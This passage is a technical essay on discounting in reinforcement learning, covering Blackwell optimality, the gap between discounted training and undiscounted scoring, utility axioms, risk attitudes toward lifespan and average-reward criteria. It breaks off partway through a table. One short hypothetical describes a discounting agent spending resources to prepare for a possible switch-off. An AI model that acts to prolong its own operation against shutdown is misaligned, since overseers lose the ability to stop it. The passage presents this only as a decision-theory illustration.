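In most simulated tasks, the discount factor does not reflect a real chance of the task ending at each step. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) trains an agent called Wayfarer with γ = 0.99 on games that can last 27,000 steps. If each step really had a 1% chance of ending the game, the average game would last 100 steps, and the chance of reaching step 27,000 would be about 10^−118. Nothing in the games corresponds to this risk. Dewanto and Gallagher call such a discount artificial because it belongs to the solution method rather than the problem.

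### Policies that stay optimal as γ approaches 1

An artificial discount should ideally not affect which policy is best, but it often does, and the best policy can switch back as γ increases. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork at which an agent goes left when γ is very small or very large, and right in between. The same happens if the left branch gives 3 points now and 16 points two steps later, while the right branch gives 16 points after one step. Left is worth 3 + 16γ² and right is worth 16γ, so left is better when γ is below 0.25 or above 0.75, and right is better in between.

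From 0.75 upwards, the choice stays the same. A policy is called Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every γ from some threshold up to 1. Blackwell proved in 1962 that such a policy exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines the proof. For a fixed policy, the value of each state is one polynomial in γ divided by another. In any state, the values of two policies are therefore either identical for all γ or equal at only finitely many points. There are finitely many policies that choose one action per state, and for any given γ, at least one of them is optimal. Their ranking in each state therefore stops changing once γ is close enough to 1.

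Grand-Clément and Petrik add that when the discount factor γ is above some threshold, every policy that is optimal for the discounted return is also Blackwell optimal. Such a policy also achieves the highest possible average reward. In principle, one could choose a γ above this threshold and use ordinary discounted methods.

However, the threshold for γ can be extremely close to 1. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) gives an example in which an agent can stay where it is for a small reward ε per step, or walk for H steps without reward to a place that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Staying is worth ε/(1 − γ) and walking is worth γ^H/(1 − γ), so the agent stays whenever ε is greater than γ^H. For any fixed γ below 1, this happens if the walk is long enough. If ε is 0.01 and the walk takes 1,000 steps, γ must exceed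 0.9954 for the agent to walk. For a walk of 100,000 steps, it must exceed 0.99995.

This example depends on the small reward for staying. If that reward were 0, an agent with perfect knowledge would set out for the distant reward at any γ above 0, because even a reward weighted by 0.00004 is greater than 0. An agent needs a high γ to pursue a distant reward when a nearby reward competes with it, or when errors in the agent's estimates are larger than the discounted reward.

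Denis shows that estimation errors can matter even above the threshold. With γ = 0.996 in the 1,000-step example, walking is the better policy, but delaying it by one step lowers the return by only γ^H − ε, or about 0.008 points. Values in this task can be as high as 250. An agent using estimates accurate to within 0.01 may therefore stay one more step, and will make the same choice at every step after that.

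Chance can raise the threshold much faster than distance can. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) constructs a task in which an agent can either do nothing for a reward of 0 or accept a penalty to try to reach a state that gives 1 point per step forever. An attempt succeeds only if several lucky moves occur in a row. Suppose the penalty is 3 points and the attempt needs 20 moves, each with probability 1/2. The chance of success is about one in a million, so the attempt is worthwhile only if 1/(1 − γ) exceeds about 3 million, a figure that doubles with each extra move.

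Raising γ raises the upper bound on utility, so the agent in this example will give up 3 points for a smaller chance of a permanent reward. The bound is still finite at any fixed γ, so the agent will refuse the trade if the chance is small enough.

Learning with a very high γ also takes more data. Allamigeon and colleagues cite learning methods whose data requirements grow roughly with the cube of 1/(1 − γ). For these methods, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 could require about a thousand times as much data.

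### Training on one return and scoring another

Researchers usually train agents on discounted returns but report undiscounted ones. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, describes this practice in the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard set of Atari games. The reported score is the average sum of rewards per episode, although the discount factor γ is central to most of the algorithms. Castro thinks the difference may be useful as a kind of test, but asks researchers to state the γ used in training and in evaluation, where it is normally 1.

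Discounted and total return can disagree considerably. In *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024) recorded agents' behaviour and found that runs with the same discounted return at γ = 0.97 varied widely in total return. They also argue that raising γ may not help if an agent can move in a loop. In their example, the agent loses 1 point and gains γ points on each lap, and loses 1 point if it leaves. The discounted agent keeps circling however close γ is to 1, and its total return falls without limit.

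But this example uses a different environment for each γ, because one of the rewards is defined as γ. If that reward is fixed at 0.99, an agent with γ = 0.99 circles and an agent with γ = 0.999 leaves, as Blackwell's theorem would suggest. The example therefore does not show that a higher γ fails in any particular environment.

Training with the γ closest to the scoring rule does not always produce the best score. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) tested agents on tasks of up to 2,000 steps, with the undiscounted return as the goal. Training with a lower γ improved that return in every task, probably because long returns are noisy and a lower γ reduces the noise, even though it makes the training goal less accurate. If the rewards at different steps vary independently with variance σ², the discounted return has variance σ²/(1 − γ²), which is about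 50σ² at γ = 0.99 and 500σ² at γ = 0.999.

Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, found both effects in NetHack, a dungeon game that takes successful human players 10,000 to 100,000 turns. They trained agents with PPO, an algorithm that adjusts a policy directly. Scores rose steadily as γ increased to 0.9995, then collapsed at higher values, probably because the return estimates became too noisy. Their own method improved scores in a way other than lengthening the horizon, by using a controller to choose which mix of rewards a second policy should pursue. It beat the best PPO agent even with the controller's γ near 0.99, although the second policy's γ stayed at 0.999. They attribute the gain to better exploration.

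Many programs do not exactly maximise the discounted return. Actor-critic methods train a policy (the actor) using a value estimator (the critic). In theory, the actor's update for step t should be multiplied by γ^t. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) report in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* that practitioners usually omit this factor but still use a discounted critic. Late steps in an episode then affect the policy as much as early ones, even though the critic discounts the rewards that follow each step.

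### Which discount factors agents use

The most common discount factor has barely changed in a decade. *Don't flatten, tokenize! Unlocking the key to SoftMoE's efficacy in deep RL* (2024) lists 0.99 as the default for DQN, which made deep reinforcement learning on Atari well known in 2015, and for its successor Rainbow. In robotics, *DT-HRL* gives 0.95 to 0.99 as the usual range and uses 0.99, even though its robot receives only one reward, when it completes the whole task.

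Some systems use longer horizons. DreamerV2, which learns a model of its environment, used a discount factor γ of 0.995 in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020). Its successor DreamerV3 has a horizon of 333 steps, or a γ of about 0.997, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) reports that DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. It also collected diamonds in Minecraft, a task that requires a long series of steps, without human demonstrations.

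Other designers derive γ from the length of the task. *XQCfD* (2026) sets the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), to a fifth of the episode length but keeps γ between 0.95 and 0.995, so the horizon never exceeds 200 steps, even if an episode lasts many thousands. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) describes the trade-off in limiting the horizon. Its agents, which adjust the settings of a search algorithm, did worse when the horizon was shorter than the episode, but larger values of γ made learning less stable.

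The instability arises partly because a network's training target includes its own estimates of later values, which keep changing. Che, Ivanovic and Pavone (2026) point out in *Short-to-Long* that a change in an estimate k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k in the target. At 32 steps, this factor is about 21 times smaller for γ = 0.9 than for γ = 0.99. Their system trains four networks with horizons of 4, 12, 35 and 100 steps. Each passes what it has learned to the next, and only the last, with γ = 0.99, chooses actions. The system beat its baseline on 40 of 57 Atari games. Its average final score was 1.06, on a scale where a human scores 1, and setting γ to 0.99 in all four networks reduced this to about 1.00. A short horizon can therefore help an agent learn without changing the goal it acts on.

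Increasing γ does not necessarily solve long tasks. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) tested a method that learns which states tend to follow others, with γ setting how far ahead it looks. Success rates on long tasks stayed low as γ rose from 0.99 to 0.999. Lowering γ does not always work either. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) considers a lower γ infeasible when the task is long and rewards are sparse, but notes that a higher γ lets errors build up in the learned values.

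Wayfarer shows how much an agent can achieve with a short horizon. It learns skills that each last several steps and uses them to reach unfamiliar parts of a game. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must find keys and cross many rooms, its median score was 5,108, compared with 4,753 for a human and 0 for DQN and Rainbow. All three agents used a γ of 0.99, so the horizon cannot explain the difference. In Skiing, however, Wayfarer scored −29,730, worse than a random player's −17,098. DreamerV3 did about as badly with a horizon more than three times as long.

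## The discounted sum judged as a utility function

A discounted sum of bounded rewards is a bounded utility function, but many coherent preferences cannot be written in this form. The reward at a step cannot depend on how the agent reached that step, and the discount factor γ must be the same for every step. Both restrictions affect which objections to timidity apply to a discounting agent.

### Which preferences fit the formula

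The theorem of Bowling and colleagues starts from the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. For any lotteries A, B and C over histories, they require:

- Completeness: the agent prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to one for a banana or chocolate.
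- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These axioms give every history a utility, but they put no limits on how utility builds up from step to step. One could call the change in utility at each step a reward, but this reward might depend on everything that happened before. The fifth axiom rules that out. Write tA for the lottery in which step t happens first and A follows. For each step t, there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 that makes these two lotteries equally good:

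- tA with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- tB with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

Setting their expected utilities equal and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(tA) + γ(t)u(B) = u(tB) + γ(t)u(A)

The gap in utility between tA and tB is therefore γ(t) times the gap between A and B. Let B be the empty history, which has utility 0, and let r(t) be the utility of step t alone. The equation becomes u(tA) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), which is the formula for a return.

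To illustrate the axiom, suppose two histories are equally likely and one extra step must come before one of them. The agent does not care which history the step delays if γ(t) is 1, but would rather delay the worse one if γ(t) is below 1.

Some ordinary preferences violate the fifth axiom. Suppose an agent wants to turn opposite ways in two successive rooms. The better turn in the second room depends on the turn taken in the first, so no reward for the second turn alone can express the goal. A designer can avoid this problem by including the first turn in the current state.

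The theorem also allows γ(t) to differ from step to step. Pitis shows how much a designer loses by insisting on a single γ. In the original version of his cliff example, nobody trips. The agent walks forever along a low, middle or high path, and can jump down one level at a time but never climb back. It assigns these utilities:

| Route | Utility |
|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 |
| Middle path forever | 0 |
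| High path forever | 50 |
| From the middle path, jump down at once | 80 |
| One step on the middle path, then jump down | 70 |
| From the high path, jump down twice at once | 70 |
| One step on the high path, then jump down twice | 60 |

With a fixed γ, one step on the middle path followed by a jump is worth the reward for that step plus 80γ. The total must be 70, so the reward is 70 − 80γ. By the same reasoning, a step on the high path has a reward of 60 − 70γ. Staying on a path forever is worth its reward divided by 1 − γ, so the middle path beats the high path by

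[(70 − 80γ) − (60 − 70γ)]/(1 − γ) = 10

This holds for every γ below 1, but the agent rates the high path 50 points above the middle one, so no fixed discount factor reproduces even the agent's ordering.

These preferences don't look irrational, and they satisfy all seven of Pitis's axioms. Four are versions of the standard axioms, and a fifth requires the agent to be indifferent between policies that produce the same behaviour. The sixth, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank its plans the same way just before and just after it takes an action. The seventh, horizon continuity, requires that as n grows, the utility of following one policy for n steps and then switching to another approaches the utility of following the first policy forever. The axioms lead to a reward and a discount factor that both depend on the state and action. In the cliff example, discount factors of 0.5 for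 steps on the high path, 0.875 on the middle path and 0.9 everywhere else fit all the utilities.

A fixed γ is less restrictive if the designer cares only about the best policy. Pitis proves that for any γ below 1, some reward function makes the agent's best policy optimal and gives it the correct value. The errors affect only inferior policies, as with the two upper paths. But a learning agent may never find the best policy, and must then choose among policies that the reward function may misrank.

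In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) derive a more general formula from a simpler axiom. They call preferences memoryless if a shared past never changes which of two futures is better. Memorylessness and the standard axioms together imply that each step has a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. The multiplier may exceed 1, so memoryless preferences do not guarantee a bound. A stronger axiom, additivity, sets every multiplier to 1 and produces the undiscounted sum. Bowling and colleagues prove that memorylessness is equivalent to their own fifth axiom if γ(t) may exceed 1.

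### Neutral towards risk in the return

An agent that maximises its expected discounted return is indifferent between a return of 50 and an even chance of 0 or 100. It is also indifferent to whether rewards at different steps are correlated. Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, uses a test for this that goes back to Scott Richard. Suppose one gamble uses a coin toss to choose which of two steps gives a reward of 1, and another uses a coin toss to choose whether both steps give it or neither does. The first guarantees a reward and the second may give none, but both have an expected return of (1 + γ)/2.

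The fifth axiom excludes many kinds of caution about the total. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent randomly receives a reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. An agent that subtracts more than 2 points per unit of variance prefers the second policy, so it chooses 0 whenever the first reward was 1. Its choice depends on a reward it has already received, which a memoryless agent would ignore.

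An agent can discount rewards without being neutral towards risk in the discounted sum. Sobel (2024) gives four axioms under which utility is an increasing function of a linear score, such as a discounted sum. This function can be curved, which makes the agent sensitive to risk in the sum. It is a straight line only if the converse of one of the axioms also holds.

Separating attitudes to risk and time has its own drawbacks. A discounting agent prefers an even chance of 10 points now or 1 point later to an even chance of 1 point now or 10 points later. The first gamble pairs the larger prize with the earlier date, and economists call the preference for it stochastic impatience. *Stochastic impatience and the separation of time and risk preferences* (Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva, 2025) shows that in a broad class of models, stochastic impatience holds only if an agent's aversion to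 risk is close enough to its aversion to uneven consumption over time. The well-known models of Epstein and Zin and of Hansen and Sargent, which separate the two attitudes, violate it for all commonly used parameters.

### The utility of a lifespan

Neutrality about the return does not make a discounting agent neutral about how long it lives. If it gets a reward of 1 for every step it is alive, a life of N steps has utility

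u(N) = (1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ)

Since γ^N equals e^(−kN) with k = −ln γ, this is an exponential curve that rises towards 1/(1 − γ). Economists measure risk aversion with the Arrow-Pratt coefficient, −u″/u′, which compares how fast the curve flattens with how fast it rises. Here u″ = −ku′, so the coefficient is k = −ln γ for every N. At γ = 0.99, it is about 0.01 per step.

Because the coefficient is constant, the agent's attitude to a gamble on extra life does not depend on how much life it already has. At γ = 0.99, an even chance of 100 or 300 steps is worth as much as 156 steps for sure, and an even chance of 1,100 or 1,300 is worth as much as 1,156. The agent is also so cautious that it would rather have 69 steps for sure than an even chance of living forever.

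An agent with no time preference can have the same attitude to lifespans. Bommier describes agents that add up rewards without discounting and then apply a curve to the total. If the curve is exponential with the same k and each step gives a reward of 1, such an agent ranks all gambles on length of life as the discounting agent does. The two differ when rewards vary. In a life of known length, the discounting agent wants the highest rewards first, while Bommier's agent does not care about their order. If the length is uncertain, Bommier's agent also wants high rewards early, because a life that was both short and low in reward would be especially bad. Bommier (2006), in *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice*, finds that constant risk aversion about length of life produces approximately exponential discounting.

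The two kinds of agent are hard to tell apart from their spending. Bommier proves that under any fixed pattern of mortality with some risk of death at every age, agents without time preference can match the spending of any agent with constant or declining discount weights as closely as desired. Their spending can differ when mortality changes. He sets the discount rate of both agents to 4% a year at age 30 under American death rates from 1937. Under the lower death rates of 1960, the rate falls to 3.75% for the agent with time preference and to about 2.3% for the agent with the exponential curve.

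Economists usually call their standard model of lifetime saving neutral towards risk about length of life, because any aversion to that risk in the model comes only from time preference. Bommier and Villeneuve, in *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life*, note that the standard literature on the value of life also assumes this neutrality. People do not seem to be neutral in this way. *Evidence on individual preferences for longevity risk*, a survey of Americans, found that about 75% of respondents were not neutral towards this risk.

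### The devil's deals at γ = 0.99

Suppose the devil offers his usual trades to a discounting agent, but in steps of life instead of years, and the agent gets a reward of 1 per step.

| Trades accepted | Steps | Probability | Discounted return if the ticket works | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.9990 | 9.56 | 9.55 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.9980 | 63.40 | 63.27 |
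| 3 | 1,000 | 0.9970 | 99.996 | 99.70 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.9960 | 100.00 | 99.60 |

The agent takes three trades and refuses the fourth. It would refuse even if the fourth ticket gave endless life, because no life is worth more than 100 points. At γ = 0.999 it would take one more trade and stop at 10,000 steps.

The agent with utility n/(n + 100) stopped at 100,000 happy years, which may seem sensible, but stopping at 1,000 steps is harder to defend. If the agent acts 15 times a second, 1,000 steps last 67 seconds, and it turns down eternity rather than accept a 0.1% lower chance of getting those 67 seconds. The objection that timid agents refuse excellent trades at low risk therefore applies in full, and at the horizons common in practice the refusals begin very early.

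### Charges that become impatience

A loss in an unlikely case can also outweigh any gain in a much likelier one. Suppose the agent gets 1,000 steps with probability 0.099, 50 steps with probability 0.001, and nothing otherwise. Someone offers to extend the 1,000 steps forever if the agent gives up the last of the 50. The expected gain is 0.099 × 100 × 0.99^1,000, or about 0.0004 points, and the expected loss is 0.001 × 0.99^49, or about 0.0006 points. The agent therefore refuses, although the gain is an unlimited number of steps and is 99 times as likely as the loss.

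Extreme risk aversion also remains. Suppose the agent must choose between two bets on a fair coin. Option A gives 1,000 good steps on heads and 10 steps of misery, at −1 each, on tails. Option B gives endless good steps on heads and 11 steps of misery on tails. The agent chooses A because B's extra good steps add only 0.004 points if the coin lands heads, while its extra step of misery subtracts 0.90 points if it lands tails. When outcomes are bad, the agent seeks risk. It prefers a 99.9% chance of endless misery, worth −99.9, to 1,000 miserable steps for sure, worth −99.996.

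In all these cases, the agent neglects the longer life because the extra steps come late. If the misery in the coin toss began after 2,000 empty steps, the extra step of misery would barely lower the discounted sum, and the agent would choose B. Under a theory on which additional happy years matter less and less, a change in timing alone would not change the choice.

### Facts the agent cannot change

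Discounting does much better on the charge that remote, unaffected facts alter an agent's choices. After n steps, the utility of the whole history is

past return + γ^n × future return

Nothing the agent does now can change the past return or γ^n, so its ranking of possible futures doesn't depend on how much reward it has already received. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use this fact to prove that memoryless agents need no record of their past to act optimally, as long as every policy has a well-defined value. Future rewards that the agent cannot influence don't affect the ranking either, because they add the same amount to the expected return of every option.

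Beckstead and Thomas derive this charge against timid theories in general, and their argument can be tested on a discounted sum. Suppose that, with probability p, the agent will live for 3,000 steps whatever it does. One option extends this life forever. The other gives the agent 3,000 steps in a separate case, with probability q, where it would otherwise get nothing. Even if q is a trillionth of p, an agent with γ = 0.99 prefers the second option, which it values about twelve times more highly than the first.

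The agent would make the same choice even if the 3,000 steps it was going to get anyway were empty. It gives up the endless life because that life starts late, not because of the good steps before it. This differs from the superficially similar galaxy example, in which lives elsewhere reduced the importance of new ones. Beckstead and Thomas count distant payoffs against a timid theory only if the theory does not somehow discount them, so their objection about remote facts mostly does not apply to a discounted sum of rewards over time.

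Discounting also removes the bet on a conspiracy theory. In the utopia example, a small benefit was worth more if the past had been horrible. With discounting, the benefit is worth the same whatever the past was like, so the agent chooses the policy that almost certainly benefits everyone.

An agent that maximizes the discounted sum can still favor other strange long shots. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that it will run for another 1,000 steps, but sees a 0.1% chance that someone is about to switch it off. It can buy either a device that makes the 1,000-step run endless or one that provides ten more steps if the switch-off comes. At γ = 0.99, the endless run adds 0.004 points in expectation and the ten steps add 0.0096, so the agent prepares for the unlikely switch-off.

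### How a cap brings remote facts back

The argument that unaffected facts cancel relies on adding rewards across steps. Within a step, the reward can be any function of the state of the world, and bounding it can make the agent's choices depend on those facts again.

Suppose a designer wants an agent to care about how many happy people there are. A reward equal to their number, W, has no upper limit, so the designer uses W/(W + 1 million), which stays below 1. If nobody else exists, creating a million happy people raises the reward for that step from 0 to 0.5. If 99 million already live in a distant galaxy, it raises the reward only from 0.99 to about 0.9901. The agent's contribution is then about 5,000 times less valuable because of people the agent cannot affect. If the reward were instead capped at one million people, the contribution would add nothing to it.

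The agent again bets on an unlikely theory. Suppose the distant population exists with probability 0.999. One option adds a million people if that population exists, and another adds 200,000 if it does not. The first raises the expected reward by about 0.0001 and the second by about 0.00017. The agent therefore chooses the second, even though it adds a fifth as many people and is 999 times less likely to do so.

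Past achievements can also affect the reward if their results last. People the agent saved long ago are part of W if they are still alive, so having saved them makes saving others less valuable. Beckstead and Thomas point out that such dependence can seem strange even when the unaffected goods are nearby.

One possible solution is to reward the agent only for the difference it makes to W. This requires an estimate of what would have happened without the agent. Beckstead and Thomas also cite objections by Greaves and colleagues to valuing only the difference one makes, and think these objections extend to all timid views. In a game where the score depends only on what the agent does, the problem need not arise.

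### The case against time preference

Several of the remaining objections depend on the discounted sum giving little weight to late steps. Pure time preference means valuing a good less only because it comes later. It excludes discounting for other reasons, such as that the reward may never arrive, that its recipient will be richer by then, or that an earlier reward could be invested.

The main objection is that the discounted sum values a reward less only because it comes later. Henry Sidgwick argued in the nineteenth century that the time at which happiness occurs cannot affect its value from an impartial point of view. In 1928 the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey called it ethically indefensible to discount later enjoyments, and blamed the practice on a weak imagination. At γ = 0.99, an agent prefers 1 point now to 20,000 points in 1,000 steps, even if it is certain to receive whichever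 it chooses.

Another objection is that pure time preference may come from an oversimplified model. *Once Upon a Time Preference* criticises the standard discounted model for using a single function to represent both aversion to risk and aversion to uneven consumption. It argues that once the model allows a general attitude to risk, a positive rate of pure time preference can be kept only by giving up some constraint of rationality. Bommier's agents show at least that impatient behaviour does not require such a preference.

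Defenders of discounting can reply that rationality only requires consistency, so preferring earlier rewards is a matter of taste. An agent with a fixed γ is consistent over time in a way that many people are not. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, someone prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but takes the $100 when the hundredth day arrives. A fixed γ prevents this reversal because the relative weight of two dates depends only on the gap between them. This defence seems fair for an agent that cares only about its own rewards, but it is much weaker if the rewards stand for other people's welfare, since those who live later have not agreed to count for less.

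An endless future may also make some impatience unavoidable. Pitis describes horizon continuity as a mild version of impatience and traces the idea to Tjalling Koopmans, who wanted near-term outcomes to still matter when the future has no end. Without such a condition, the distant future could determine every choice. Horizon continuity only requires that the influence of sufficiently distant choices eventually fade, so it doesn't support any particular γ, or a constant one.

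In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) reviewed research on how people weigh costs and benefits at different times. According to Pitis, they concluded that the discounted model has little empirical support as a description of how people behave. He replies that people often violate principles of rationality, so their behaviour cannot refute the model as a standard of rationality. By the same reasoning, people's impatience cannot justify the model.

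Designers who use γ only to make learning easier do not need to defend time preference as a value. For them, the neglect of later rewards is a practical fault, which they can reduce by raising γ. But −ln γ is both the agent's discount rate and its aversion to risk about how long it lives, so raising γ also makes the agent more willing to take risks with the length of its life.

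## Average reward over an endless future

A discounting agent neglects late rewards because γ is below 1, but at γ = 1 the sum over an endless future may be infinite. The long-run average gives every step the same weight and still stays finite. For a policy π, it is

r(π) = the limit, as n grows, of (expected sum of the first n rewards)/n

If all rewards lie between −3 and +1, as the can-collecting robot's do, the average of any number of them does too, and so does the limit of those averages. An agent whose utility for a history is its long-run average reward therefore has a bounded utility function without discounting. Dewanto and Gallagher trace the average-reward criterion to Howard, who examined it in 1960.

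The limit of the average reward does not always exist. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives an example in which rewards come in runs of doubling length: 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four, 0 for eight, and so on. The average so far keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. A designer could use the lower of these values as the history's utility, which would keep the utility bounded. The problem does not arise in a task with finitely many states if the agent follows a fixed rule for choosing actions.

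### Finite gains count for nothing

An agent that earns −1 per step for a billion steps and +1 per step from then on has a long-run average reward of 1, the same as if it had earned +1 from the start. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, points out that an agent can follow any policy for the first k steps and an optimal one afterwards without lowering its average, as long as the early steps do no lasting damage.

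Permanent changes, by contrast, affect the expected average however unlikely they are. Suppose an agent that would otherwise earn 0 per step can choose between a guaranteed point on each of the next billion steps and a gamble with a one in 10^100 chance of raising its reward by 0.001 per step forever. The billion points add nothing to its average, and the gamble adds 10^−103 in expectation, so it gambles. It would choose the gamble over any finite bonus, at any probability above zero. A discounting agent values the gamble at no more than 10^−103/(1 − γ), so at any ordinary γ it takes the points.

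This agent values all the devil's tickets equally, because a life of 10^50,000 years has a long-run average reward of 0, just as a life of one year does. But it would trade any ticket for a chance of living forever, however small.

The agent is still timid by Beckstead and Thomas's definition, because its utility has an upper bound. If it is sure of 0.95 per step forever and no reward exceeds 1, it refuses any gamble that has less than a 95% chance of success and otherwise yields zero reward. However, it assigns the same utility to every finite life, so it gives up any of them as readily as a reckless agent would. It behaves like the civilisation that devotes almost all its resources to searching for infinite value. An agent with a bounded utility function can therefore be as obsessed with the infinite as an agent with an unbounded one.

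This matters even for an agent that will almost certainly be switched off. If it is sure to stop at some point, every policy has an average reward of 0, so the criterion can't rank them. If it assigns a probability of one in a trillion to running forever, only that possibility affects its choices.

### Breaking ties with differential value

Average reward also says little about which states are good to be in. *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* notes that, under common assumptions, the average is the same from every starting state, so *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) looks at differences between states as well. The differential value of a state measures these differences. It is the expected total of how far each later reward lies above or below the average r:

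(R(1) − r) + (R(2) − r) + (R(3) − r) + …

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loop of three states, A, B and C. The step from A to B earns 3 and the other two earn 0, so the average reward is 1. Subtracting this average from each reward, starting from A, gives 2, −1 and −1, repeating, and the running total cycles through 2, 1 and 0. Since the total never settles, one takes its average, 1, as A's value. The same calculation gives −1 for B and 0 for C.

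Discounted values contain the same information plus a large constant:

discounted value = r/(1 − γ) + differential value + an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1

At γ = 0.99, the three states have discounted values of 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Each is 100 plus roughly its differential value.

An agent can use differential value to choose among policies with the same average. If two policies enter the same loop at the same time, but one collects a bonus of 5 on the way, its differential value is 5 higher. Some ties remain even then. A single point at the first step and a single point at the second give the same average and the same differential value. Dewanto and Gallagher describe a series of finer criteria, proposed by Veinott in 1969, that compare discounted values as γ approaches 1:

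- Multiplying the difference between two policies by 1 − γ gives the difference in their averages.
- If the averages are equal, the difference itself gives the difference in differential value.
- If those are equal too, dividing by 1 − γ separates the policies further. The early point is worth 1 − γ more than the late one, so it wins by 1.

With finitely many states, continuing in this way eventually leaves only the Blackwell optimal policies.

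Tie-breaking makes finite bonuses count, but only when the averages are exactly equal, so the agent still takes the one-in-10^100 gamble. It also violates the continuity axiom. Suppose A is a reward of 1 per step forever, B is a single reward of 1, and C is no reward. The agent ranks B between A and C. It prefers any mixture of A and C to B if the mixture gives A some chance, however small, and a mixture with no chance of A is C, which is worse than B. No mixture of A and C is therefore exactly as good as B, so no single utility function represents these preferences.

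### Agents that wait forever

Hutter's 2003 article describes a case in which an agent works longer as its horizon grows. An agent that works for s days in a row, earning nothing, can then take s² days of holiday at 1 point per day. If it will live for 10,100 days, its best plan is to work for the first 100 and rest for the remaining 10,000. Alternating between two days of work and four days off would earn only about 6,733 points. In general, the agent should choose s so that s + s² equals its lifetime. As the lifetime grows, so does s, and in the limit the agent works forever and earns nothing. Hutter sums this up as "immortal agents are lazy" and raises it as a difficulty for giving AIXI an infinite horizon.

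The trouble comes from taking the limit of the best finite plans, which is to work forever. That plan's long-run average reward is 0, the worst possible. The agent could instead work one day and rest one, work two and rest four, work three and rest nine, and so on. After 100 rounds it would have rested on 98.5% of days, and its average reward would approach 1 as the rounds continued.

An agent that maximizes average reward and replans every day can postpone its holiday forever, although each plan it makes is optimal. One more day of work before the first holiday doesn't change the long-run average, and the same is true tomorrow. Discounting gives the agent a reason to stop postponing. At γ = 0.99, the best repeating schedule is 11 days of work followed by 121 days off.

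*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a simpler case. An agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9, and pressing at step 100 earns 0.99. Without discounting, waiting one more step before pressing always earns more, but never pressing earns 0, so no policy is best. Returns had no upper limit in the earlier waiting task, but here they all lie between 0 and 1, which shows that bounded utility does not guarantee that a best policy exists.

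The utility function in this example is not continuous over histories. This kind of continuity, which differs from the continuity axiom, requires that events far enough in the future make little difference to utility. Here, an agent that has waited a million steps can still end up with almost 1 or with 0. Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy exists if utility is continuous in this sense and the agent has finitely many actions. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous in this sense because late steps carry so little weight. With γ = 0.99, steps 10 and 11 tie as the best times to press.

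Average reward does not help in this case either, because a single reward leaves the average at 0 no matter when it comes. A short planning window that moves with the agent also fails. In an earlier version of the example, Hutter considers an agent that always looks two steps ahead. At every step, it finds that waiting once and then pressing is better than pressing now, so it never presses.

### When average and discounted value agree

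Hutter (2006) studied when the two criteria give the same number in the long run. He allowed any discount weights that never increase and have a finite sum. The discounted value from step k is the weighted sum of all rewards from that step on, divided by the sum of their weights, so it stays within the range of a single reward. His main theorem is that if the average of the first m rewards has a limit as m grows, and the discounted value from step k has a limit as k grows, the two limits are equal. This holds for every sequence of bounded rewards, in any environment.

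Whether one limit guarantees the other depends on how fast the horizon grows with the agent's age. Hutter measures the horizon as the sum of the weights from the current step onward, divided by the current weight. For a constant γ this is always 1/(1 − γ). For weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) at step k, it is k + 1, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older.

- If the horizon grows in proportion to k or faster, a limit for the average guarantees one for the discounted value.
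- If it grows in proportion to k or more slowly, a limit for the discounted value guarantees one for the average.

Three sequences of rewards, all made of ones and zeros, show why the condition matters.

| Rewards | Average | Constant γ = 0.99 | Weights 1/(k(k + 1)) | Weights 1/(k ln² k), horizon grows faster than k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | Alternates between 0.4975 and 0.5025 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
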